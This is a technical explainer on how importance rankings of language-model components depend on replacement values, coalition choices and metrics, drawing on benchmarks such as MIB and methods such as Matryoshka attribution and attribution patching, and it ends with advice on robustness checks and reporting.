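CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards components that help the model give the right answer, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its harmful components, so 0 is best. If $f$ is 2 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a circuit that matches the model at every size, but CMD is also 1, a poor result.

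### Each test favours its own setting

The tests differ in all three choices:

| Test | Removal procedure | What stays intact | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Set by the tester | Everything except the top $k$ | Probability |
| Insertion | Set by the tester | Only the top $k$ | Probability |
| Correlation (Shah and colleagues) | Zeroed weights | Random sets of a fixed size | Logit margin |
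| ROAR | Removal from the data, then retraining | All inputs except the top-ranked | Accuracy |
| CPR and CMD | Counterfactual | Only the top-ranked | Logit difference |

No ranking can beat the one from exact leave-one-out scores at the first step of a deletion curve if the test uses the same replacement values, metric and prompts as the scores, because the top-ranked component is by definition the one whose removal does the most damage. First-in scores have the same advantage at the first step of an insertion curve. In the earlier example with four components, the deletion test favors a ranking that starts with C, and the insertion test favors one that starts with A, B or D.

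Changing only the replacement value can also change the winner. Suppose the output is the sum of three independent heads. P always outputs 5, Q has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and R has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The score is the mean squared change in the output. Under zero ablation, P scores 25, R scores 5 and Q scores 4. Under mean ablation, Q scores 4, R scores 1 and P scores 0, which reverses the ranking. The table shows the damage as a tester removes heads in each order.

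| Ranking | Tested with | One head removed | Two removed | Three removed | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, R, Q (from zeros) | Zeros | 25 | 50 | 54 | 43 |
| Q, R, P (from means) | Zeros | 4 | 9 | 54 | 22.3 |
| P, R, Q (from zeros) | Means | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Q, R, P (from means) | Means | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

When the test uses the removal rule that produced either ranking, removing that ranking's top components does about twice as much damage as removing the other ranking's. New prompts from the same distribution would give the same result, so testing on them cannot show which ranking is right.

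This problem appeared early in studies of image classifiers. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) found that changing the image used to fill in removed pixels altered both the importance maps and the curves used to evaluate them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that predictions decay partly because isolated pixels make an image unnatural. This effect resembles Li and Janson's spoofing.

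*MIB* directly compares three replacement values in language models. For each value, it scores edges with EAP, a fast gradient estimate of each edge's effect. All the CMD tests used counterfactual activations. The last column is for a model with a known circuit, discussed below.

| Replacement value used for scoring | CMD, GPT-2 small, IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5, IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
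|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual scoring beat mean scoring in ten of the 11 combinations of task and model and tied in the other. The *MIB* team had expected this, because counterfactual scoring most closely resembles the test. Optimal constants still won narrowly on IOI in Qwen-2.5, so resembling the test helps a scoring method but does not guarantee that it wins.

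A score can do badly on a test that uses the same removal procedure if the coalitions differ. Exact patching of one edge at a time had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where a gradient method scored 0.01. The exact scores came from fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also measure the effect of removing one edge at a time, whereas the test removes most of the model at once.

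### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, take this dependence on the test to its logical end and train the scores to do well on the test. All scores start at zero, and each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a number $k$ at random, from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. Convert each score $s_i$ into a weight between 0 and 1, $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$. Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function, and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the weights add up to $k$.
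3. Run the model with each component's output mixed, using a share $\alpha_i$ of its current activation and $1-\alpha_i$ of its activation on the paired prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

Raising $k$ raises every weight, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones, and one ranking has to work at every size. Drawing $k$ uniformly counts all sizes equally, as the Shapley value does, but concentrates on coalitions of components that currently rank highly instead of random coalitions.

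With swapped activations, the method came first on *MIB*'s public leaderboard, averaging a CPR of 5.6 for edges against 1.95 for the runner-up. For whole heads and MLP blocks, the method averaged 2.06 on the validation data. The best gradient methods were AttnLRP (1.32), which changes the rules for passing gradients backwards, and Expected Gradients (1.31), which takes gradients at random points between the two prompts.

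A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model did. Because $|1-f|$ is never less than $f-1$, the same circuits must have an average CMD of at least 4.6. Random rankings of edges had CMDs of only 0.68 to 0.75 in *MIB*. The ranking that leads the benchmark on CPR is therefore much worse than random on CMD. It does find components that promote the right answer, but anyone who wants a circuit that imitates the model would do better to train the ranking for imitation.

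Arora and colleagues compared importance scores trained on two objectives across ten tasks. Scores trained on logit difference had an average CPR of 1.67, while scores trained to minimise KL divergence averaged 0.98, close to the value of 1 for a circuit that matches the model at every size. Both sets of scores averaged 0.52 on Compactness, a metric that measures how often the circuit's output favours the original answer and gives small circuits more weight.

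The circuit sizes used in training also mattered. For MLP neurons in a Llama model, the standard version scored lower on Compactness than Integrated Gradients on seven of eight tasks and tied on the other. A version trained with small circuit sizes $k$ drawn more often, which is closer to how Compactness weights them, scored higher than Integrated Gradients on six tasks, tied on one and scored lower on one.

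The direction of the intervention had a similar effect. Scores did best when the test corrupted the same group of components as the training, whether that was the top $k$ or everything outside it. On the standard CPR test, exact denoising of one component at a time was barely better than a random order, trailing the new method by 1.78 on average, compared with 1.79 for the random order. Exact noising trailed by 0.92.

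When Arora and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, Matryoshka attribution still did well, but the strong gradient methods lost much of their advantage. AttnLRP had been level with Expected Gradients but now did much better. Changing only the test's replacement value could therefore change which of the two a researcher chooses.

The team trained new scores with zeros for the zeroing test, so the method's success there shows that the training procedure can adapt to either removal rule, but not that its rankings are robust. To test robustness, the team would have to train a ranking on swapped activations and grade that same ranking with zeros.

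### Can a known mechanism break the tie?

A model with a built-in mechanism seems to provide a neutral test, since a ranking can be compared with the components the model's builders meant it to use. *MIB* trained such a model, based on the earlier InterpBench project, to perform IOI with a known circuit. It scored each ranking by the probability that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it.

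The order here was the reverse of that in the counterfactual tests. EAP scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with counterfactual activations. This is weak evidence for means, because the gaps are small, the test used only one model, and a different gradient method that used counterfactual activations had the highest score, 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 average for random rankings, so it tended to rank the circuit's edges below the others. Comparing rankings with a known circuit can therefore identify a method that does this badly, even when it can't separate the leading methods.

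A test also can't determine which replacement value is correct in general. Every step of the program in Miller and colleagues' compiled model is known, yet its correct circuit under zero ablation differs from its correct circuit under resampling. Someone has to choose a removal rule before defining the correct circuit.

Hand-studied circuits in trained models are another possible check. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Matryoshka attribution and AttnLRP give a high rank to head 9.6, one of the three main name-copying heads, but Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and exact interventions on single heads put it near the bottom. Self-repair could explain the low rank under exact interventions. But the published circuit is not a neutral standard either. All the methods give a low rank to head 11.2, which the published analysis lists as a backup, and the circuit was itself identified with removal and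 patching experiments.

### More than one circuit can pass

Hadad and colleagues' toy network had two faithful circuits with no components in common, and a trained language model can also have two circuits that share few edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of edges that could perform IOI with every other edge zeroed. They then searched again, penalising the reuse of edges from the first set. With either set, GPT-2 produced the correct name every time. The sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the model's edges, and shared only 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

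The paper argues that such alternatives coexist in the model's normal operation, and that tests which reward recovery of one known circuit, or the smallest circuit, are wrongly based on there being a single mechanism. The experiment does not fully support the first claim. When the team zeroed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing, although 93% of the second set's edges were still active. So the second set works when almost everything else is inactive, but keeping most of it is not enough when the rest of the model is running. The second claim is better supported, because two nearly separate circuits passed the same test.

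In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied a more controlled task. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next command in short logic proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs need one rule and others combine several, so the researchers know which single-rule skills each combined proof requires.

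Sheng and Fu took the circuits for the simple skills in a combined proof, kept only those components and replaced the rest. The model retained about 92% of its correct predictions. With components from the wrong skills, it still retained 72% to 77%, compared with 30% to 33% for random sets of the same size. Sheng and Fu think cues in the proofs' shared format contribute to the high retention with the wrong components. A researcher who compared the wrong circuit only with random sets would have seen a large advantage and might have concluded that the circuit carried out the rule.

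The same study shows how a minor convention for breaking ties can create agreement between circuits. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten heads in an ordinary model with those in a version in which 75% of the weights are zero. The Jaccard index was 0.666 on prompts that both models solved. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by head number, which favoured the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the same scores gave an index of 0.028. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), had described the selected heads as stable.

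### Is there one correct setting?

Li and Janson come closest to claiming that a test can show which ranking is right, at least for the choice of replacement value. They recommend optimal constants because these isolate lost information. If isolating lost information gives a better view of the mechanism, the constants should help to recover a known circuit. In the *MIB* model, they did no better than means. This is only one test, and it is imperfect because the *MIB* team fitted the constants to task performance instead of the intact model's output. Even if the constants had clearly done better, that would not show that every researcher should be asking about lost information.

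Miller and colleagues consider the removal rule part of the task's definition, so components have no correct ranking until someone states the rule. *MIB* largely agrees, noting that if the paired IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. This view explains why P and Q trade places, but it does not make all rankings equally good, because errors remain once the rule is fixed. Its main danger is that researchers who did not state the task beforehand can always dismiss a failed test by saying that it defined a different task.

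Lu and colleagues would judge a ranking by the action it is supposed to guide. Their results support this, since removal scores were a poor guide to whose prompt to optimise. The finding that each training direction of Matryoshka attribution does best on its own test also supports it. This approach gives an engineer a clear criterion, but it is less useful to someone who wants to understand a model and has no particular change in mind. The most relevant scores can also take a lot of computation.

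These positions are largely compatible. Li and Janson answer one question well, Miller and colleagues explain why the question must be chosen first, and Lu and colleagues supply a way to choose it when a researcher has a decision to make. They disagree about whether a researcher with no decision to make should have a default. No removal test can settle that dispute, because the test would need its own removal rule.

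### What a good result establishes

A test can show that a score predicts the effects of a stated class of interventions. The claim is strongest when the test uses prompts and removals that were not used to compute the score. Shah and colleagues' correlation test does this for random removals of a given size.

Sheng and Fu checked their head rankings with two removal procedures. They had ranked heads by counting the selected connections that passed through each one. They then measured each head's effect separately, first with mean ablation and then with activations from other prompts. For each of nine tasks, they checked whether the ten selected heads were among the 100 with the largest effects, out of 1,024. About 9 of the 90 selections would fall in that group by chance.

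| Removal procedure | Ordinary model | Model with 75% of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| Counterfactual ablation | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 |

The connection counts are therefore informative about the effects of single removals under both procedures, although the tie-breaking rule also influenced which heads were selected. Even in the best case, about half of the selected heads were not among the 100 with the largest effects. The counts would be reasonable for choosing heads to investigate, but a poor basis for deciding which one to delete.

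## How can a researcher check whether a ranking is robust?

A robustness check compares rankings from different settings and works out how much they would have differed without any change of setting. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down the question that the ranking should answer, and the decision it will guide, if there is one.
2. Choose the replacement value, coalition distribution and metric that match the question. This is the baseline setting.
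3. Score the components with exact removals where possible, and save the outputs for every prompt.
4. Measure how well the baseline ranking agrees with itself on different prompts.
5. Change one choice at a time, measuring self-agreement again in each new setting.
6. Change two or three choices together.
7. Report the comparisons with their uncertainty, and word the claim to fit them.

An engineer who plans to replace one head with its average output should start with leave-one-out scores, mean ablation on typical inputs, and the performance measure that matters to users. A researcher studying how a model chooses between two names would do better with paired prompts and the logit difference. Both should choose their baseline settings before seeing any rankings, because with a dozen defensible settings available, they could easily find one that ranks a favoured head first.

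### How well does the ranking agree with itself?

A researcher can split the prompts at random into halves A and B, score the components on each half in the first setting, and correlate the two sets of scores to get $r_1$. Doing the same in the second setting gives $r_2$. The researcher then correlates the first setting's scores on A with the second setting's scores on B, repeats this with the halves exchanged, and averages the two correlations to get $r$. The two settings should use different halves because a few odd prompts in a shared half would shift both rankings together and make them look too similar.

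If each score is a true value plus independent noise, the noise shrinks the correlation between settings by a factor of $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$. Dividing by that factor estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

$$r_{\text{true}}\approx\frac{r}{\sqrt{r_1r_2}}$$

Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. The same observed correlation of 0.6 can lead to quite different conclusions:

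| Correlation between settings | Self-agreement, setting 1 | Self-agreement, setting 2 | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |

In the top row, noise explains little of the disagreement, so the settings rank the components differently. In the bottom row, rankings from different settings agree as well as rankings from the same setting, so there is no evidence of a difference. This doesn't prove the settings are the same, since an observed correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.6 would lower the corrected value to 0.83.

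All three correlations must come from the same number of prompts. The formula $2r/(1+r)$ converts a self-agreement of 0.6 between halves to about 0.75 for rankings that use twice as many prompts. Dividing a full-data correlation by half-data self-agreement would therefore overcorrect and could hide a real difference.

The correction is only approximate for rank correlations, because noise isn't additive in ranks. It reshuffles the many components with scores near zero and leaves well-separated ones in place. It is worth repeating the split a hundred times to see how much the result varies, and also comparing top-$k$ lists within and between settings.

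A random split also puts every sentence template in both halves, so it measures agreement only on new prompts from the same templates. Since GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different templates, testing a claim about a whole task requires a second split that puts all prompts from the same template in the same half.

### Bootstrapping over prompts

Bootstrapping means drawing a new set of prompts from the existing ones, with replacement, and recalculating the scores. For leave-one-out scores, this needs no new model runs if the researcher saved each prompt's result. A thousand resamples give an interval for each score and show how often each component ranks in the top $k$.

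Suppose four heads score 2.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.4, each with an independent standard error of 0.1. The top head stays first in practically every resample, and the same three heads almost always make up the top three. But the second and third heads swap places in about a quarter of resamples, so the top-2 list is unstable. Cutting the list at a clear gap in the scores is safer than cutting at a round number.

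Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, but stress that this figure is tentative. The circuits in their own resampling experiment averaged 0.56. Agreement between resamples slightly overstates the agreement between fresh sets of prompts, because all the resamples are drawn from the same original prompts. If scores from fresh sets would correlate at 0.6, scores from two bootstrap resamples would correlate at about 0.71. Bootstrap agreement therefore shouldn't be used as $r_1$ or $r_2$ in the correction.

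Resampling prompts gives a reliable interval only if the prompts are independent. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) vary the counts and order of two symbols in otherwise fixed prompts. Three of their four orderings allow only one prompt for each count, so a batch of 96 contains 96 copies of the same prompt. They give no sampling interval for those orderings, because bootstrapping identical prompts would produce an interval of zero width and falsely suggest certainty. When two of their questions concern the same set of reports, they resample the pair together. Prompts that share a template should also be resampled together.

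### Errors that more prompts cannot remove

A ranking can agree with itself perfectly and still be wrong if the scores are estimates. Attribution patching, the simplest of the gradient methods, estimates the effect of replacing component $i$'s activation on a prompt $x$ with its activation on a paired prompt $x'$:

$$\hat e_i=\bigl(a_i(x')-a_i(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}(x)$$

Here $m$ is the metric, and the formula assumes that $m$ keeps changing at its initial rate. If $m=a^2$ and the activation $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the metric rises by 8, but the formula estimates a rise of $2\times2=4$.

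EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Five evenly spaced points, starting at 1, would raise the estimate in this example to 7.2. But EAP-IG usually blends the prompts themselves, which changes every other component too, so its score may not equal the effect of changing one component alone, even with unlimited points. Wu and colleagues improve the average by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, which gave them their steadier circuits. RelP instead changes the backward calculation, treating attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants.

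*RelP* (2025), which introduced that method, compares both kinds of estimate with exact activation patching on 100 IOI prompts. The table shows Pearson correlations with the exact effects.

| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large, attention outputs | 0.461 | 0.965 |
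| GPT-2 large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |

Attribution patching is excellent for attention in the small model but useless for MLP blocks in the large one. Its accuracy varies just as much between models that control robots. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.972 with exact patching in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.097 in π0.5. For edges, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between estimated and exact effects. So a researcher can't assume that an estimator that worked on one model or type of component will work on another.

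The weak agreement that Li and Subramani found between EAP-IG and RelP (a correlation of 0.36 for scores and an overlap of 0.23 for circuits) reflects errors like these in both approximations. It also reflects a difference in direction, because RelP took its gradients on the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averaged over points from the corrupted prompt most of the way to the clean one. Prompt sampling can't explain the low correlation, since both methods scored the same examples with the same metric. The correlation doesn't measure the effect of changing a removal procedure, because neither method removes anything, and it doesn't show which method is closer to the exact effects.

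Collecting more prompts doesn't help when an estimator's errors repeat across sets of prompts, and such an estimator would easily pass a split-half test. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, define the error as the exact effect minus the estimate. In a small test on GPT-2, each component's error on one set of prompts closely matched its error on another, and four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

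They propose measuring a few components exactly and using the errors to correct the other estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, they measured 256 neurons per layer, including a representative sample, and shifted every unmeasured neuron's estimate by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to check the largest estimates exactly. The correction improves a ranking less, because adding the same number to every unmeasured score leaves their order unchanged. Both approaches identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly.

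Corrections learned on earlier prompts are specific to each component, so they can reorder the scores, but they are riskier. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

Checking only the top of an estimated ranking will miss important components that the estimator scored near zero. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of such misses: saturated attention, where the gradient is near zero, and positive and negative effects that cancel. It recommends exact patching of random subsets of the low-scoring components, which gives a statistical limit on the size of any missed effects. The subsets need to be random because the largest estimates aren't representative of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the largest estimates to correct the others, the average error rose in eight of nine cases.

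For large models, a sound compromise is to use estimates to shortlist components, then compute exact scores for the shortlist and a random sample of the rest. Exact leave-one-out scores for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small take so little compute that estimates are unnecessary. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) judges gradient estimates against exact patching, which is reasonable within one setting but doesn't show that the setting suits the question.

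### Change one choice, then several

When two choices change at once, a large difference can't be traced to either. In one example from Méloux and colleagues, EAP-IG selected 28 edges for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using mean activations and adding up the scores. Using counterfactual activations and medians instead gave a circuit with a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the original. Their results for the intermediate step help to separate the two changes:

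| Replacement value | How scores are combined | Edges | Jaccard index with the first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum | 28 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Sum | 16 | 0.571 |
| Counterfactual | Median | 10 | 0.086 |

An index of 0.571 for sets of 28 and 16 edges means the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger, since 16/28 is 0.571. So changing the replacement value dropped 12 edges and added none. Changing how scores were combined produced a circuit that shares only three edges with the original. This is one example without reruns, so some of the difference may be noise, but it shows why a report should give the sizes of two circuits along with their overlap.

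Changing one choice at a time is not enough either, because choices can interact. Suppose a model's logit difference is 6 on every prompt. With mean ablation, removing head A lowers it by 7 on 10% of prompts and by 4 on the rest, while removing head B lowers it by 5 on half the prompts and has no effect on the others. With zero ablation, removing A lowers it by 8 on 10% of prompts and by 5 on the rest, while removing B lowers it by 8 on half the prompts and has no effect on the others.

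| Setting | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, logit difference | 4.3 | 2.5 | A |
| Zero, logit difference | 5.3 | 4 | A |
| Mean, accuracy (points lost) | 10 | 0 | A |
| Zero, accuracy (points lost) | 10 | 50 | B |

Someone who changed only the replacement value, and then only the metric, would conclude that A always ranks first.

Testing every combination of settings may not require a separate set of runs for each. For example, three replacement values, two coalition distributions and three metrics make 18 combinations, but only six sets of runs are necessary because all three metrics can be computed from the same saved outputs.

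### When a rerun changes as much as the input does

The induction study by Makou and colleagues is a good example of a self-agreement check. They tested whether five Pythia models copy rare and common words with different circuits. Each prompt contains five words, a target, ten other words and the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. There were five conditions: four bands of word frequency and a mixed control. They used three fresh datasets for each condition and ran ACDC on all five models, which produced 75 circuits.

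| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, circuits for rare and common words overlap by 0.366, but circuits from the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385, so the low overlap between rare and common words is not strong evidence of different mechanisms. Word frequency detectably affects which edges ACDC selects, since the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero in every model, but the effect is tiny compared with the variation between reruns.

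To test whether the differences mattered, the team took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, so they seem generally useful. To confirm that their method could find a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected this. A robustness check needs a control like this, because a method that never finds a difference would make every ranking look robust.

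The conclusion about removal rules is less secure. With resampled activations, the added edges helped their own band slightly more than the others. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the resampling, because it was not significant with zeros or means. But with zeros, the added edges improved accuracy in the three largest models by at most 0.4 percentage points, so there was almost no improvement to compare between bands. With means, the advantage in those models was larger than under resampling (5 to 7 points compared with 2 to 3), and it was not significant only because the results were noisier. Comparing effect sizes, with intervals, would have been more informative than comparing which effects were significant.

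### Keep the heads fixed, or choose them again?

A researcher can change the setting and check whether the same heads still have a large effect, or whether they would still be selected by score. Li and colleagues ran both checks, which can give different answers.

The prompts contain 200 letters, each a B or a C, and ask the model to choose "various" or "successful". Neither answer is correct. The behaviour under study is how much the logit difference between these words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. For each ordering of the letters, a search chose up to 12 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M whose removal reduced the effect and whose activations reproduced it when copied from prompts with the other count. Removal and copying are scored separately, and the best possible score for each is 1.

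The team then kept these heads fixed and tried eight combinations of removal and copying rules. They used zeros, means and resampled activations for removal, and five kinds of replacement for copying, including means, matched prompts and random draws. The table gives the lowest score across all eight.

| Order of the letters | Lowest removal score | Lowest copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
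| Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Even in the worst case, removing the heads eliminated about half the effect or more. In a separate run of the study, random heads from the same layers had removal scores of 0.02 to 0.07. The claim that these heads influence the behaviour therefore holds when the replacement value changes, but whether they meet the study's own standard, 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for copying, depends on that value. The results cover only eight of the 15 possible pairings, and five of those eight use zeros for removal.

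Changing the metric made more difference. When the team measured the preference between "cat" and "dog", the original heads had a removal score of 0.38, while a new search found heads that scored 0.64. The two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.24. For "yes" and "no", the original heads scored 0.77 and newly chosen ones 0.81, although the two sets had a Jaccard index of only 0.61. Heads can therefore keep most of their effect in a setting that would not have selected all of them. A researcher can check a claim about particular heads by retesting only those heads, but checking a claim about a *ranking* requires rescoring every component.

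A search over many sets of heads will also find something by chance. To allow for this, Li and colleagues randomly swapped the high-count and low-count labels within pairs of prompts and repeated the entire search 99 times. None of those searches matched the original result. Testing only the final set of heads would not have accounted for the search that selected it. The prompts used to choose the top components should also be separate from those used to measure their effects, because a component can rank first partly by luck.

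### What to report

Readers can interpret a ranking only if they know everything that defines it. The entries below describe an invented study.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Components and positions | 144 heads, at the last token |
| Direction | Corrupt one head in a clean run |
| Replacement value | Mean over 2,000 prompts from the same templates |
| Coalition distribution | Leave-one-out, with later heads free to respond |
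| Metric and averaging | Logit difference, averaged over prompts without normalising |
| Calculation | Exact removals, no gradient estimates |
| Prompts | 400 from 20 templates, none used to choose the heads |
| Uncertainty | Self-agreement of 0.93 between halves; 1,000 resamples by template |
| Alternatives | Counterfactual activations; accuracy |

The report should give the scores with their signs and sizes. A list of ranks doesn't show whether the top head is far ahead of the next or nearly tied with it, and a ranking by absolute size can put a harmful head beside a helpful one. If many scores are equal, the report should also state how the software breaks ties.

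Researchers should report the result of at least one reasonable alternative beside the main result, even if it weakens the main result. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular analysis choices, and to vary the strength of an intervention, such as the amount of noise, instead of relying on a single value.

The claim should then go no further than the comparisons. The invented study might be tempted into this sentence:

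> Head 7.3 is the most important head for choosing the right name.

Its results support a narrower one:

> On 400 prompts from 20 templates, replacing head 7.3's output with its mean lowered the logit difference by 1.4 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.6), more than replacing any other single head did. Head 7.3 also ranked first when counterfactual activations were used instead of means, but it ranked sixth when the metric was accuracy.
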